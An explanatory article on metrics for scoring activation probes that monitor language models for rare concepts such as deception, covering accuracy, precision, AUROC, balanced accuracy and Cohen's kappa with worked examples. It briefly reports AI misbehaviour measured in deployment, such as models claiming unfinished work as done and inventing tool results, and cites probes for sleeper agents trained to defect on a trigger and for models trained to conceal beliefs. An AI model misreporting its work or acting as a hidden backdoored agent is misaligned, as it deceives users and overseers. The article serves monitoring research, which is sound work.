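# Choosing metrics for AI probes that look for rare concepts

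## What is a probe, and what does it mean to score one?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and outputs a score for one concept, such as deception or a plan to cause harm. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, working with image-recognition networks, and safety researchers now use them to monitor chatbots and agents. Much of their appeal is that they add very little computation, since the model already computes its activations in order to reply. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than monitoring with a medium-sized language model.

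A probe for a common concept is fairly easy to grade, but many of the concepts that matter for safety appear in perhaps one conversation in a thousand, or far fewer. When a concept is that rare, one standard metric can make a probe look good while another makes the same probe look bad.

### From activations to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, usually several thousand of them. These numbers are the activations. Researchers typically pick one layer, often near the middle of the stack, and treat each token's list as a vector **x**. A linear probe turns that vector into a single number:

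score = **w** · **x** + b

Here **w** is a vector of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant called the bias. The dot product **w** · **x** multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. With three activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.5, 1, 2) and a bias of −0.5, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The vector **w** is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a token lies along it. Many probes then apply the sigmoid function, which converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 (0.5 becomes 0.62) without changing their order.

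Two common ways to find the direction are difference of means and logistic regression. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) ran both through one pipeline in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Difference of means, the simpler method, subtracts the average activation of the negatives (examples without the concept) from that of the positives (examples with it). Logistic regression adjusts **w** and b step by step to reduce a loss. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, each training transcript has a label y of +1 or −1 and adds log(1 + e^(−y × score)) to that loss. A positive with a score of 3 adds about 0.05, while a negative with the same score adds about 3.05, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

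The difference of means can work with very little data. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a post on "defection probes", which its researchers tested on sleeper agents, models they had trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these probes took its direction from just two texts, in which a user asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

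A conversation contains many tokens, and the monitor usually needs one score for the whole of it. The step that merges the token scores is pooling. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules on a probe for high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical or investment advice:

- the mean over all tokens
- the maximum
- the last token alone
- an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight
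- an average with learned weights, which they call an attention probe
- the highest mean over any short run of consecutive tokens

The three averages over all tokens worked best and using only the last token consistently worked badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context.

For other concepts, the mean is a poor choice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, some of which they had buried in very long prompts full of ordinary code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of the buried requests, because a short harmful passage barely changes an average over so many harmless tokens. When they kept the training recipe but changed the pooling to the maximum of a moving average, misses fell to 1.73%, but false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to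 13.55%. Any metric for a probe therefore measures the pooling rule along with the direction, and the pooling rule can matter as much. Pooling also helps determine the alarm unit, which is whether one alarm is counted per token, turn, conversation or whole task.

### From a score to a decision

Someone has to choose a threshold score above which the probe raises an alarm. Each alarm can be right or wrong, and so can each decision not to raise one, which gives four possible outcomes.

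Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are deceptive, and a probe at its chosen threshold flags 90% of the deceptive conversations and 1% of the honest ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 (caught) | 999 (false alarms) | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 (missed) | 98,901 (correctly left alone) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the basic rates are fractions of these counts.

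| Rate | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | positives among all examples | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Recall, also sensitivity or true-positive rate | positives that the probe flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | negatives that the probe flags | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
| Precision | alarms that are real positives | 90 / 1,089 = 8.3% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions among all decisions | 98,991 / 100,000 = 99.0% |

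Only about one in twelve flagged conversations is deceptive, even though the probe's accuracy is 99%. A probe that never flagged anything would have even higher accuracy. Recall and FPR each use a single column of the first table, so adding more honest conversations of the same kind doesn't change either. Precision and accuracy use both columns, so they depend on the prevalence.

Filling in the table also requires someone to sort the conversations into columns, which is hard for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model whose prompt tells it to play a dishonest character may be deceiving, or it may only be following instructions in a piece of fiction. If the label is wrong, a correct alarm is counted as false, or a false alarm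 as correct.

### Sliding the threshold

A probe's recall and FPR at a given threshold are together called an operating point, and the worked example shows one of many. When the threshold is above every score, the probe flags nothing, so recall and FPR are both zero. As the threshold drops, the probe flags more conversations of both kinds, and neither rate can fall. When the threshold is below every score, the probe flags everything and both rates are 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR across all thresholds. A good probe's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because the first conversations it flags are mostly true positives.

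AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. The worked example has 100 × 99,900 pairs of one positive and one negative, nearly ten million, and AUROC is the share of them that the probe puts in the right order. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same threshold sweep. The worked example is the point at 90% recall and 8.3% precision. As the threshold falls, precision can rise or fall, depending on whether the next few conversations flagged are deceptive. Once the probe flags everything, recall is 100% and precision equals the prevalence, 0.1%. AUPRC is the area under this curve. A random scorer gets an AUPRC of roughly the prevalence, about 0.001 here, compared with an AUROC of 0.5.

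### Positives in training, in testing and in deployment

The share of positives can differ between a probe's training data, its test data and the traffic it monitors once deployed. People can easily apply a figure from one setting to another without noticing.

Developers choose the share of positives in the training data, and they often make it one half. Bajwa and Poesio build their training data from pairs in which one member shows the behaviour and the other does not. An even mix gives the probe enough positives to learn from, but it also affects the bias term. Suppose a well-calibrated logistic-regression probe, trained on an even mix, outputs 0.5 for some conversation. In that mix, the conversation is as likely to be positive as negative. If only one conversation in a thousand is positive in deployment, and nothing else has changed, the same output corresponds to a 0.1% chance that the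 conversation is positive. The score before the sigmoid would have to reach ln 999, about 6.9, for that chance to be 50%. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC does not change, but a threshold of 0.5 no longer corresponds to a 50% chance.

Test sets are frequently balanced too. McKenzie and colleagues subsampled theirs to 50% high-stakes and 50% low-stakes examples. This does no harm to recall or FPR, provided that the test examples resemble the real ones. (They had also discarded examples with ambiguous stakes, which real traffic will contain, so some optimism in the error rates is likely.) Precision is another matter:

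precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has 98.9% precision on a balanced test set, but 8.3% when only 0.1% of examples contain the concept. Kramár and colleagues largely avoid this dependence on prevalence by keeping attacks and harmless prompts in separate datasets and reporting one error rate for each.

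The share in deployment is the one that decides how many alarms are false, and for a long time outsiders could only guess at it. Some measurements now exist. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran automated graders over about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Per 100,000 assistant turns they found:

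| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished work that the model had not done | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools, such as inventing a tool's results | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 |
| Helping or praising extremist causes | 4.6 |

The worked example's prevalence of 0.1% falls between the rates for everyday dishonesty at the top of the table and dangerous assistance at the bottom. The comparison is loose because the table gives rates per turn, while the example counts conversations. If turns were independent, a rate of 15.9 per 100,000 turns would mean that about 0.16% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one case. The lower rows also count only harmful requests that the model complied with. Prevalence would be higher for a probe that looks for harmful requests, including refused ones, than for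 one that looks for harmful replies.

Failure rates are much higher in test suites than in production, since test designers pick prompts that tend to cause failures. On OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed graphic violence 16.9% of the time. The rate in production was 13.7 per 100,000 turns, more than a thousand times lower.

Deceptive intent in the strict sense is probably rarer than anything in the table. Smith and colleagues use the term "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, which excludes much careless or habitual falsehood. They think it is quite possible that current models show none in natural settings. Similarly, Anthropic reported that it found no long-horizon strategic deception when monitoring its model Mythos 5.1. It did find misaligned workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of completions,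 all aimed at finishing the user's task.

Positives are also likely to be rare because a capable model with a hidden aim would have reason to behave well nearly all the time and to act on the aim only when it expected to escape notice. The sleeper agents were built to imitate this pattern. Harmful plans by users are rare because most people come to a chatbot for help with code, homework or writing. Rare cases still matter, but Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. If a sample contains no positives, recall is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

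### What the metric is for

Researchers score probes for at least three purposes, and a metric that suits one of them can be useless for another.

Some people want to know whether a concept can be read from the activations at all. AUROC suits this purpose because it needs no threshold and reflects any tendency of positives to score higher than negatives. Anthropic's two-text probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agents, so the activations did contain the information. That figure needs a baseline, though. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The researchers traced this to how prominent the coming misbehaviour was in the activations, and they suspected that their method of planting the trigger might be partly responsible. They left open whether naturally arising deception would look the same.

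Others want to choose between two probes. Bajwa and Poesio use AUROC for this too, because logistic-regression scores centre on zero and raw difference-of-means scores do not, so no single threshold is fair to both. But the winner can depend on the metric. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, the probes had a higher mean AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, but lower recall at 1% FPR, which is the share of positives caught at the threshold where 1% of negatives trigger an alarm.

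A company deciding whether to use a probe as an alarm needs an operating point and a rough estimate of the prevalence. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91, but at 1% FPR the best of them caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where false alarms directly affect users, though a probe could still work as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive check. At those rates, a probe in the worked example would miss 57 of the 100 deceptive conversations, and about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

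## Why does raw accuracy flatter a probe when the concept is rare?

The probe in the worked example makes 1,009 mistakes on 100,000 conversations, so its accuracy is 98.99%. A rule that never flags a conversation makes 100 mistakes, one for each deceptive conversation, so its accuracy is 99.9%. The rule scores higher on accuracy even though it catches none of the deception and the probe catches 90% of it.

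A constant predictor gives the same answer to every input. When that answer is the more common class, researchers also call it a majority-class baseline, and its accuracy equals that class's share of the examples. The rarer the concept, the closer this accuracy is to 100%.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

A probe makes a correct decision when it flags a positive or leaves a negative alone. The number of positives it flags is recall times the number of positives. The number of negatives it leaves alone is specificity, which is one minus the FPR, times the number of negatives. Adding the two and dividing by the number of examples gives

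accuracy = recall × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

The same derivation appears in *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018), a study of when newborns can come off a ventilator. In the worked example, accuracy is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.0009 + 0.98901 = 0.98991. Nearly all of it comes from not flagging honest conversations, and recall can never contribute more than 0.1 percentage points. If the probe stopped catching any deception but its FPR fell from 1% to 0.9%, its accuracy would rise from 98.99% to 99.00%, so a developer tuning for accuracy would prefer the version that catches no deception.

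As prevalence approaches zero, specificity alone determines accuracy. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a paper on antibody tests, makes this point but still defends accuracy as the goal, because patients care most about getting a correct result and even a test with exceptional sensitivity can be wrong half the time when few people have the condition. This defence works if both kinds of mistake matter equally, which is hard to accept for a probe that looks for harmful plans. A false alarm may take a few minutes of someone's time, while a miss may do much more harm.

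A probe is more accurate than the rule that never fires exactly when the real cases it catches outnumber its false alarms, because each catch removes one of that rule's mistakes and each false alarm adds one. Its precision must therefore be above 50%. At 0.1% prevalence and 90% recall, this requires an FPR below about 0.09%, roughly a tenth of the value in the worked example.

Accuracy can rise or fall as a concept gets rarer. If recall and specificity are fixed, accuracy changes linearly with prevalence, with a slope of recall minus specificity, so a test whose recall exceeds its specificity loses accuracy as positives get rarer. *Dynamic performance and scenario-based screening strategy of six COPD questionnaires* simulated the accuracy of six questionnaires for a chronic lung disease as prevalence ran from 5% to 95%. Accuracy rose with prevalence for four of them, fell for one and stayed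 almost flat for the last. The largest change was 35 percentage points, caused by prevalence alone. For this reason, Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, separate a test's accuracy in screening the general population from its accuracy in diagnosing individual patients.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists were arguing about this problem in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pooled the results into one table, and *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the same counts.

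| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% overall. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time and required no study of the weather. Gilbert thought Finley had committed a "serious fallacy" by treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

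Yet Finley could tell dangerous days from safe ones. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others, a ratio of about 33. His recall was 55% and his FPR 2.6%. Accuracy hides this skill because 72 false alarms outnumber 28 hits. Murphy's monthly counts make it possible to check the 50% rule on real forecasts:

| Month and length of forecast | "Tornado" forecasts | Correct ones | Finley's accuracy | Always "no tornado" |
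|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 43 | 6 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8 hours | 25 | 11 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8 hours | 10 | 8 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16 hours | 22 | 3 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Finley's forecasts were more accurate than a constant answer of "no tornado" only in the 8-hour forecasts for May, the one group in which most of his tornado forecasts were correct. But he caught only 8 of that group's 14 tornadoes. In April he caught 11 of 14, so those forecasts had better recall despite their lower accuracy.

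Some of the labels may also have been wrong. Finley warned that his roughly 800 reporting stations could not cover the districts properly, so some of the 72 apparent false alarms may have correctly predicted tornadoes that nobody reported.

Gilbert first dropped the 2,680 correct negatives and divided the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed. That gives 28 / 123, or 22.8%, while always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero. Because the result still depended on how common the event was, he then subtracted the hits that random forecasting would produce, about 1.8 in this case, from both the numerator and denominator, which lowered the score to 21.6%. Cohen's kappa later applied a similar correction for chance to accuracy itself. In the same year as Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed recall minus FPR, which is 0.523 for Finley's forecasts. Ecologists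 now call this measure the true skill statistic.

### The opposite error: trusting a balanced test

Testing on equal numbers of positives and negatives removes the constant predictor's advantage. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) trained probes to recognise invented citations, and balanced both the training and test data 1:1 by discarding examples from the larger class. On such a set the constant predictor gets 50%, and accuracy is the plain average of recall and specificity. The probe in the worked example would get 94.5%, and a drop in either rate would lower that score.

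Other figures from the balanced set can mislead when applied to deployment. The probe's precision, for example, drops from 98.9% to 8.3% because deployment has 999 negatives for every positive instead of one, and so 999 times as many false alarms per real case.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, October 2026) shows, in an experiment with video models, that thresholds can fail in the same move. The researchers trained probes to tell whether a model had already seen the part of a video that answers a given question. Each probe was a logistic regression on the unchanged model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They labeled a window of video "ready" if the benchmark's timestamps showed that it contained the relevant evidence, whether or not the model answered correctly.

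They then tested one probe on OVO-Bench, a benchmark it had not been trained on, without changing its direction or threshold. In the probe's original data, 68.8% of windows were ready, compared with 13.1% of the 3,913 scored windows in OVO-Bench. The probe labeled 99.3% of the new windows ready, and its accuracy was 13.8%, about the same as labeling every window ready. The old threshold was useless on OVO-Bench, but the probe kept most of its ability to rank windows, with an AUROC of 0.748 compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself.

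To repair the threshold, the researchers shifted it to fit eight labelled videos from the new data and averaged the result over 200 random draws. Each OVO-Bench video has about 93 scored windows, so eight videos provide about 740 examples. They compared the result with that of the best possible threshold, chosen using all the labels, and with that of always giving the more common answer.

| Test data | Prevalence | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, eight videos | Accuracy, best threshold | Accuracy, constant answer |
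|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |

The experiment covered twelve test pools, seven of which had a prevalence between 13% and 29%. On those seven, accuracy was on average 23.3 percentage points lower with the old threshold than with the best one, and refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos recovered 92.7% of the loss. The other five pools were balanced, like the data used to standardise most of the probes. On those five, accuracy with the old threshold was within 0.8 points of the best, and refitting on eight videos made it worse.

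The 92.7% recovery is weak evidence of a repaired detector, because always answering "not ready" does about as well. Across the seven pools, the best threshold beat that constant answer by at most 2.8 points, and on OVO-Bench it fell 0.13 points short. (A threshold above every score would match the constant answer exactly, so the search presumably didn't extend that far.) Most of the gain from the eight videos came from the probe no longer labeling everything "ready". Ben-Ami and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and they judge the probe by its ranking and by how much it helps a model choose when to answer.

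Another threshold, chosen on the eight videos to maximize recall minus FPR, gave an accuracy of only 69.6% on OVO-Bench, about 17 points lower than the other method. The lower accuracy doesn't mean this threshold is worse for catching ready windows, because when positives are this scarce, a threshold that catches more of them will often admit even more false alarms. The concepts in this experiment were fairly common by the standards of safety monitoring. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a perfect probe would be only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than always answering "no".

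### Baselines and control tasks

Probing researchers have long known that an accuracy figure needs a baseline, and the simplest is the majority-class baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots probe accuracy at each layer against this baseline, but warns that the margin above it overstates how well the probes detect whether an answer is correct. For one group of questions, most of the margin disappeared when the researchers compared the probe with a classifier that used only features of the prompt.

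In 2019, researchers had a different concern, that a probe with many adjustable weights might learn a task by itself from almost any detailed description of the input. Its accuracy would then reveal little about the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this on ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with such labels, so a probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

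| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise random labels nearly as well as it learns grammar. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's small lead in accuracy might arise because word identities are easier to read there.

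Critics agreed that a control was needed but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task is very unlike natural language and that the best model for it would only memorise. In real English, for example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. Capacity is also less of a concern for some of today's safety probes. As *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out, a difference-of-means direction that comes from a separate set of examples has not been fitted to the test data.

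The method still appears in the field's textbooks, including the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The simplest method derived from it is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did this with probes that sorted conversations into five categories. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%, so they used 29% as the baseline for their real probe, which reached 51%.

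Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on shuffled control labels, so it has the same defect as accuracy when the concept is rare. Suppose 0.1% of both the real and control labels are positive. A probe that learns only to answer "no" is 99.9% accurate on the control task, so even a perfect probe on the real task has a selectivity of only 0.1 percentage points. Real and shuffled labels are still worth comparing, but with recall at a fixed FPR or with AUROC.

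### Balanced accuracy and what it leaves out

The simplest repair is to average recall and specificity with equal weight, whatever the prevalence:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

The probe in the worked example has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%, and a rule that always gives the same answer has 50%. Balanced accuracy gives the figure a balanced test set would yield, without discarding any data. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) has a short proof that balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when the examples are weighted so that the two classes have equal total weight.

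Switching from raw to balanced accuracy can reverse a ranking. Mendi and Bent studied when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, which was appropriate at about 13% of the moments in their data. They prompted two language models for a decision without asking for reasoning first. GPT-4o missed every opportunity to speak and spoke at 6.5% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. GPT-5.1 missed 31% of the opportunities and spoke at 47% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. At 13% prevalence, those rates imply a higher raw accuracy for GPT-4o than for GPT-5.1 (81% versus 55%), but GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is lower (47% versus 61%). For their own probes, Mendi and Bent reported AUROC first and balanced accuracy second, and cautioned that raw accuracy can also understate what a probe has found.

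A constant answer always has a balanced accuracy of 50%, which makes failures easy to recognise. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on 13 models they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Two detectors from earlier work had balanced accuracies of 52% and 50%, about the same as a constant answer. A new probe reached 65%. A language model that read the tested models' written reasoning reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

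Balanced accuracy doesn't account for prevalence, so it doesn't reflect the number of false alarms. In the worked example, it gives one deceptive conversation the same weight as 999 honest ones. A second probe with 99% recall and a 10% FPR would also have a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. It would catch nine more deceptive conversations than the first probe, but someone would have to review 8,991 more false alarms.

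In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model was about to take an unsafe action with a tool, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood. They used balanced accuracy to choose which layer to read. The three models they studied took unsafe actions at very different rates. The precision column below is calculated from their other figures.

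| Model | Unsafe responses | Accuracy | Constant answer | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 2,560 | 93.8% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 1.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 318 of 2,559 | 83.2% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,715 of 2,541 | 73.4% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 86% |

The Qwen probe has the highest balanced accuracy because it caught both unsafe responses. Bonás and colleagues warn against relying on that result, since both responses came from the same family of scenarios. The probe also raised 158 false alarms, or 79 for every unsafe response it caught. The Llama probe has the lowest balanced accuracy of the three, but about six in seven of its alarms were correct.

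## What does Cohen's kappa correct, and why does it fall as the concept gets rarer?

Cohen's kappa is accuracy corrected for chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 to measure how well two judges agree, and machine-learning researchers later used it to score classifiers by treating the classifier as one judge and the true labels as the other. A classifier that never flags the concept always gets a kappa of zero, so it loses the advantage it has under plain accuracy when the concept is rare. But kappa is hard to compare across datasets, because the same probe can score 0.89 on one and 0.15 on another.

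### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A probe's observed agreement is its accuracy. Its expected agreement is the accuracy it would have if it raised the same number of alarms on randomly chosen conversations. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

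Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows why the correction is needed with four invented observers who each answer yes or no about 100 cases. Observer A answers yes 20 times. Observer B agrees with A on 80 cases, and so does observer C, who answers no every time. Observer D answers yes 20 times, independently of A, and still agrees with A on 68 cases. Kappa is 0.37 for B and zero for both C and D.

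In the worked example the probe flags 1.089% of conversations, and 0.1% are deceptive. If the alarms fell at random, an alarm would coincide with deception in 0.01089 × 0.001 = 0.00001 of conversations, and the absence of an alarm would coincide with honesty in 0.98911 × 0.999 = 0.98812. Expected agreement is therefore 0.98813. Observed agreement is 0.98991, so

kappa = (0.98991 − 0.98813) / (1 − 0.98813) = 0.00178 / 0.01187 = 0.150

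Kappa is easier to picture as the share of chance mistakes that a probe avoids. Placing this probe's alarms at random would produce about 1,187 mistakes. The probe makes 1,009, which is 178 fewer, or 15%, so its kappa is 0.15. The rule that never fires has no alarms to place at random, so it avoids no mistakes and its kappa is 0. Finley's tornado forecasts do better, with a kappa of 0.36.

### One probe at four prevalences

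Write r for recall, f for the FPR, p for prevalence and q for the flag rate, the share of all examples that the probe flags:

q = pr + (1 − p)f

Random alarms would miss p(1 − q) and falsely flag q(1 − p), and those two terms add up to one minus expected agreement. The probe itself misses p(1 − r) and falsely flags (1 − p)f. The top of the kappa formula is the difference between the two totals:

p(r − q) + (1 − p)(q − f)

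From the definition of q, r − q equals (1 − p)(r − f), and q − f equals p(r − f). Each term is therefore p(1 − p)(r − f), which gives

kappa = 2p(1 − p)(r − f) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The table applies this to the probe from the worked example, with 90% recall and a 1% FPR throughout.

| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | False alarms per positive example | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
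| 50% | 0.945 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.981 | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.988 | 9.99 | 0.15 |

Accuracy rises slightly as the concept gets rarer, but expected agreement rises much faster and leaves almost nothing for the probe to add.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(1 − p) makes the cause plainer:

kappa = 2(r − f) / [1 + (r − f) + false alarms per positive example + misses per negative example]

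When positives are rare, misses per negative example are negligible. False alarms per positive example equal f(1 − p)/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks and f stays fixed, so kappa tends to zero. At very low prevalence, kappa falls almost in proportion to prevalence. This probe's kappa is 0.017 at 0.01% prevalence. A lower FPR would prevent the fall. With an FPR of 0.01% instead of 1%, kappa at 0.1% prevalence would be 0.90.

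As the share of positive examples drops from 50%, this probe's kappa first rises, peaking at 0.91 when about 24% of examples are positive, and then falls. That is why the top two rows of the table match. At exactly 50%, kappa equals the true skill statistic, which is recall minus FPR.

### Is the fall a flaw?

The medical literature has discussed this problem since at least 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, reproduce both with tables of 100 cases. In one table, two raters agree on 40 yes cases and 45 no cases, and kappa is 0.70. In another, they agree on 80 yes cases and 5 no cases, and kappa is only 0.32, even though they still agree on 85 of the 100 cases.

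The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters differ more in how often they answer yes. For example, suppose two pairs of raters each agree on 60 of 100 cases. In the first pair, the raters answer yes 60 and 70 times, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, they answer yes 60 and 30 times, and kappa is 0.26.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using an unrealistic "always guess" model of how raters behave. For example, two experts may both label most cases positive because most cases are positive, but kappa will attribute much of their agreement to chance.

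Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, go further and argue that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa. One of their examples has one true positive, one false alarm, one correct negative and a growing number of misses. Kappa falls to −0.21 at four misses, then rises to −0.02 at 100. This matters little for probes, because kappa is negative in all their two-class examples of the effect, which means the classifier is already doing worse than chance. If a probe does better than chance, every extra miss or false alarm lowers its kappa.

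The paradoxes also depend on the premise that equal agreement deserves an equal score, which is doubtful when the concept is rare. Two detectors could each make 100 mistakes on the worked example's 100,000 conversations. One never fires, so it misses all 100 deceptive conversations. The other catches 90, misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms. Both are 99.9% accurate, but few people would want a metric that scored them the same. Their kappas are 0 and 0.64.

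Delgado and Tibau acknowledge that kappa's defenders consider it useful as long as readers also look at how often each answer occurs. Kappa can be defended for probes because its fall reflects a real change. When eleven of every twelve alarms are false, an alarm is weaker evidence that the concept is present than it was on a balanced test set.

Critics of kappa want to measure how well a probe separates positives from negatives, which shouldn't depend on how many of each the dataset contains, while defenders want to measure how good its decisions are on one particular stream of examples. The two can differ widely, as they do for the unsafe-action probes of Bonás and colleagues. The Qwen probe had higher recall (on only two positives) and a lower FPR than the Llama probe, but its kappa works out at 0.02, compared with about 0.44 for the Llama probe, because the Qwen model so rarely did anything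 unsafe.

Anyone deploying a monitor needs an answer to the defenders' question, but kappa gives only a crude one because it doesn't weight misses and false alarms separately. In the worked example, a kappa of 0.15 means twelve reviews for each deceptive conversation found, which a company might consider a small workload. The verbal scales often used with kappa don't help either. On one that Bland reproduces, values above 0.80 are "almost perfect" and values up to 0.20 are "slight", so the same probe gets both labels at different prevalences.

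### Attempts to adjust for prevalence

The best-known repair is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which Byrt and colleagues proposed in 1993. It fixes expected agreement at one half, whatever the data look like. For two classes the formula becomes

PABAK = (accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × accuracy − 1

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so it ranks any set of probes exactly as accuracy does. In the worked example, the probe gets 0.980 and the rule that never fires gets 0.998. The name is misleading because PABAK still changes with prevalence, and the same probe gets 0.89 on a balanced test set.

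Other replacements for kappa have a similar problem. Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but computes expected agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' yes rates. When a category is rare, this is close to zero, whereas kappa's expected agreement is close to one. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B-statistic, partly because it stays closer to the observed agreement when the categories are uneven. For a rare concept this is a drawback. In the worked example, both AC1 and the B-statistic give the rule that never fires a higher score (0.999) than the probe (0.990).

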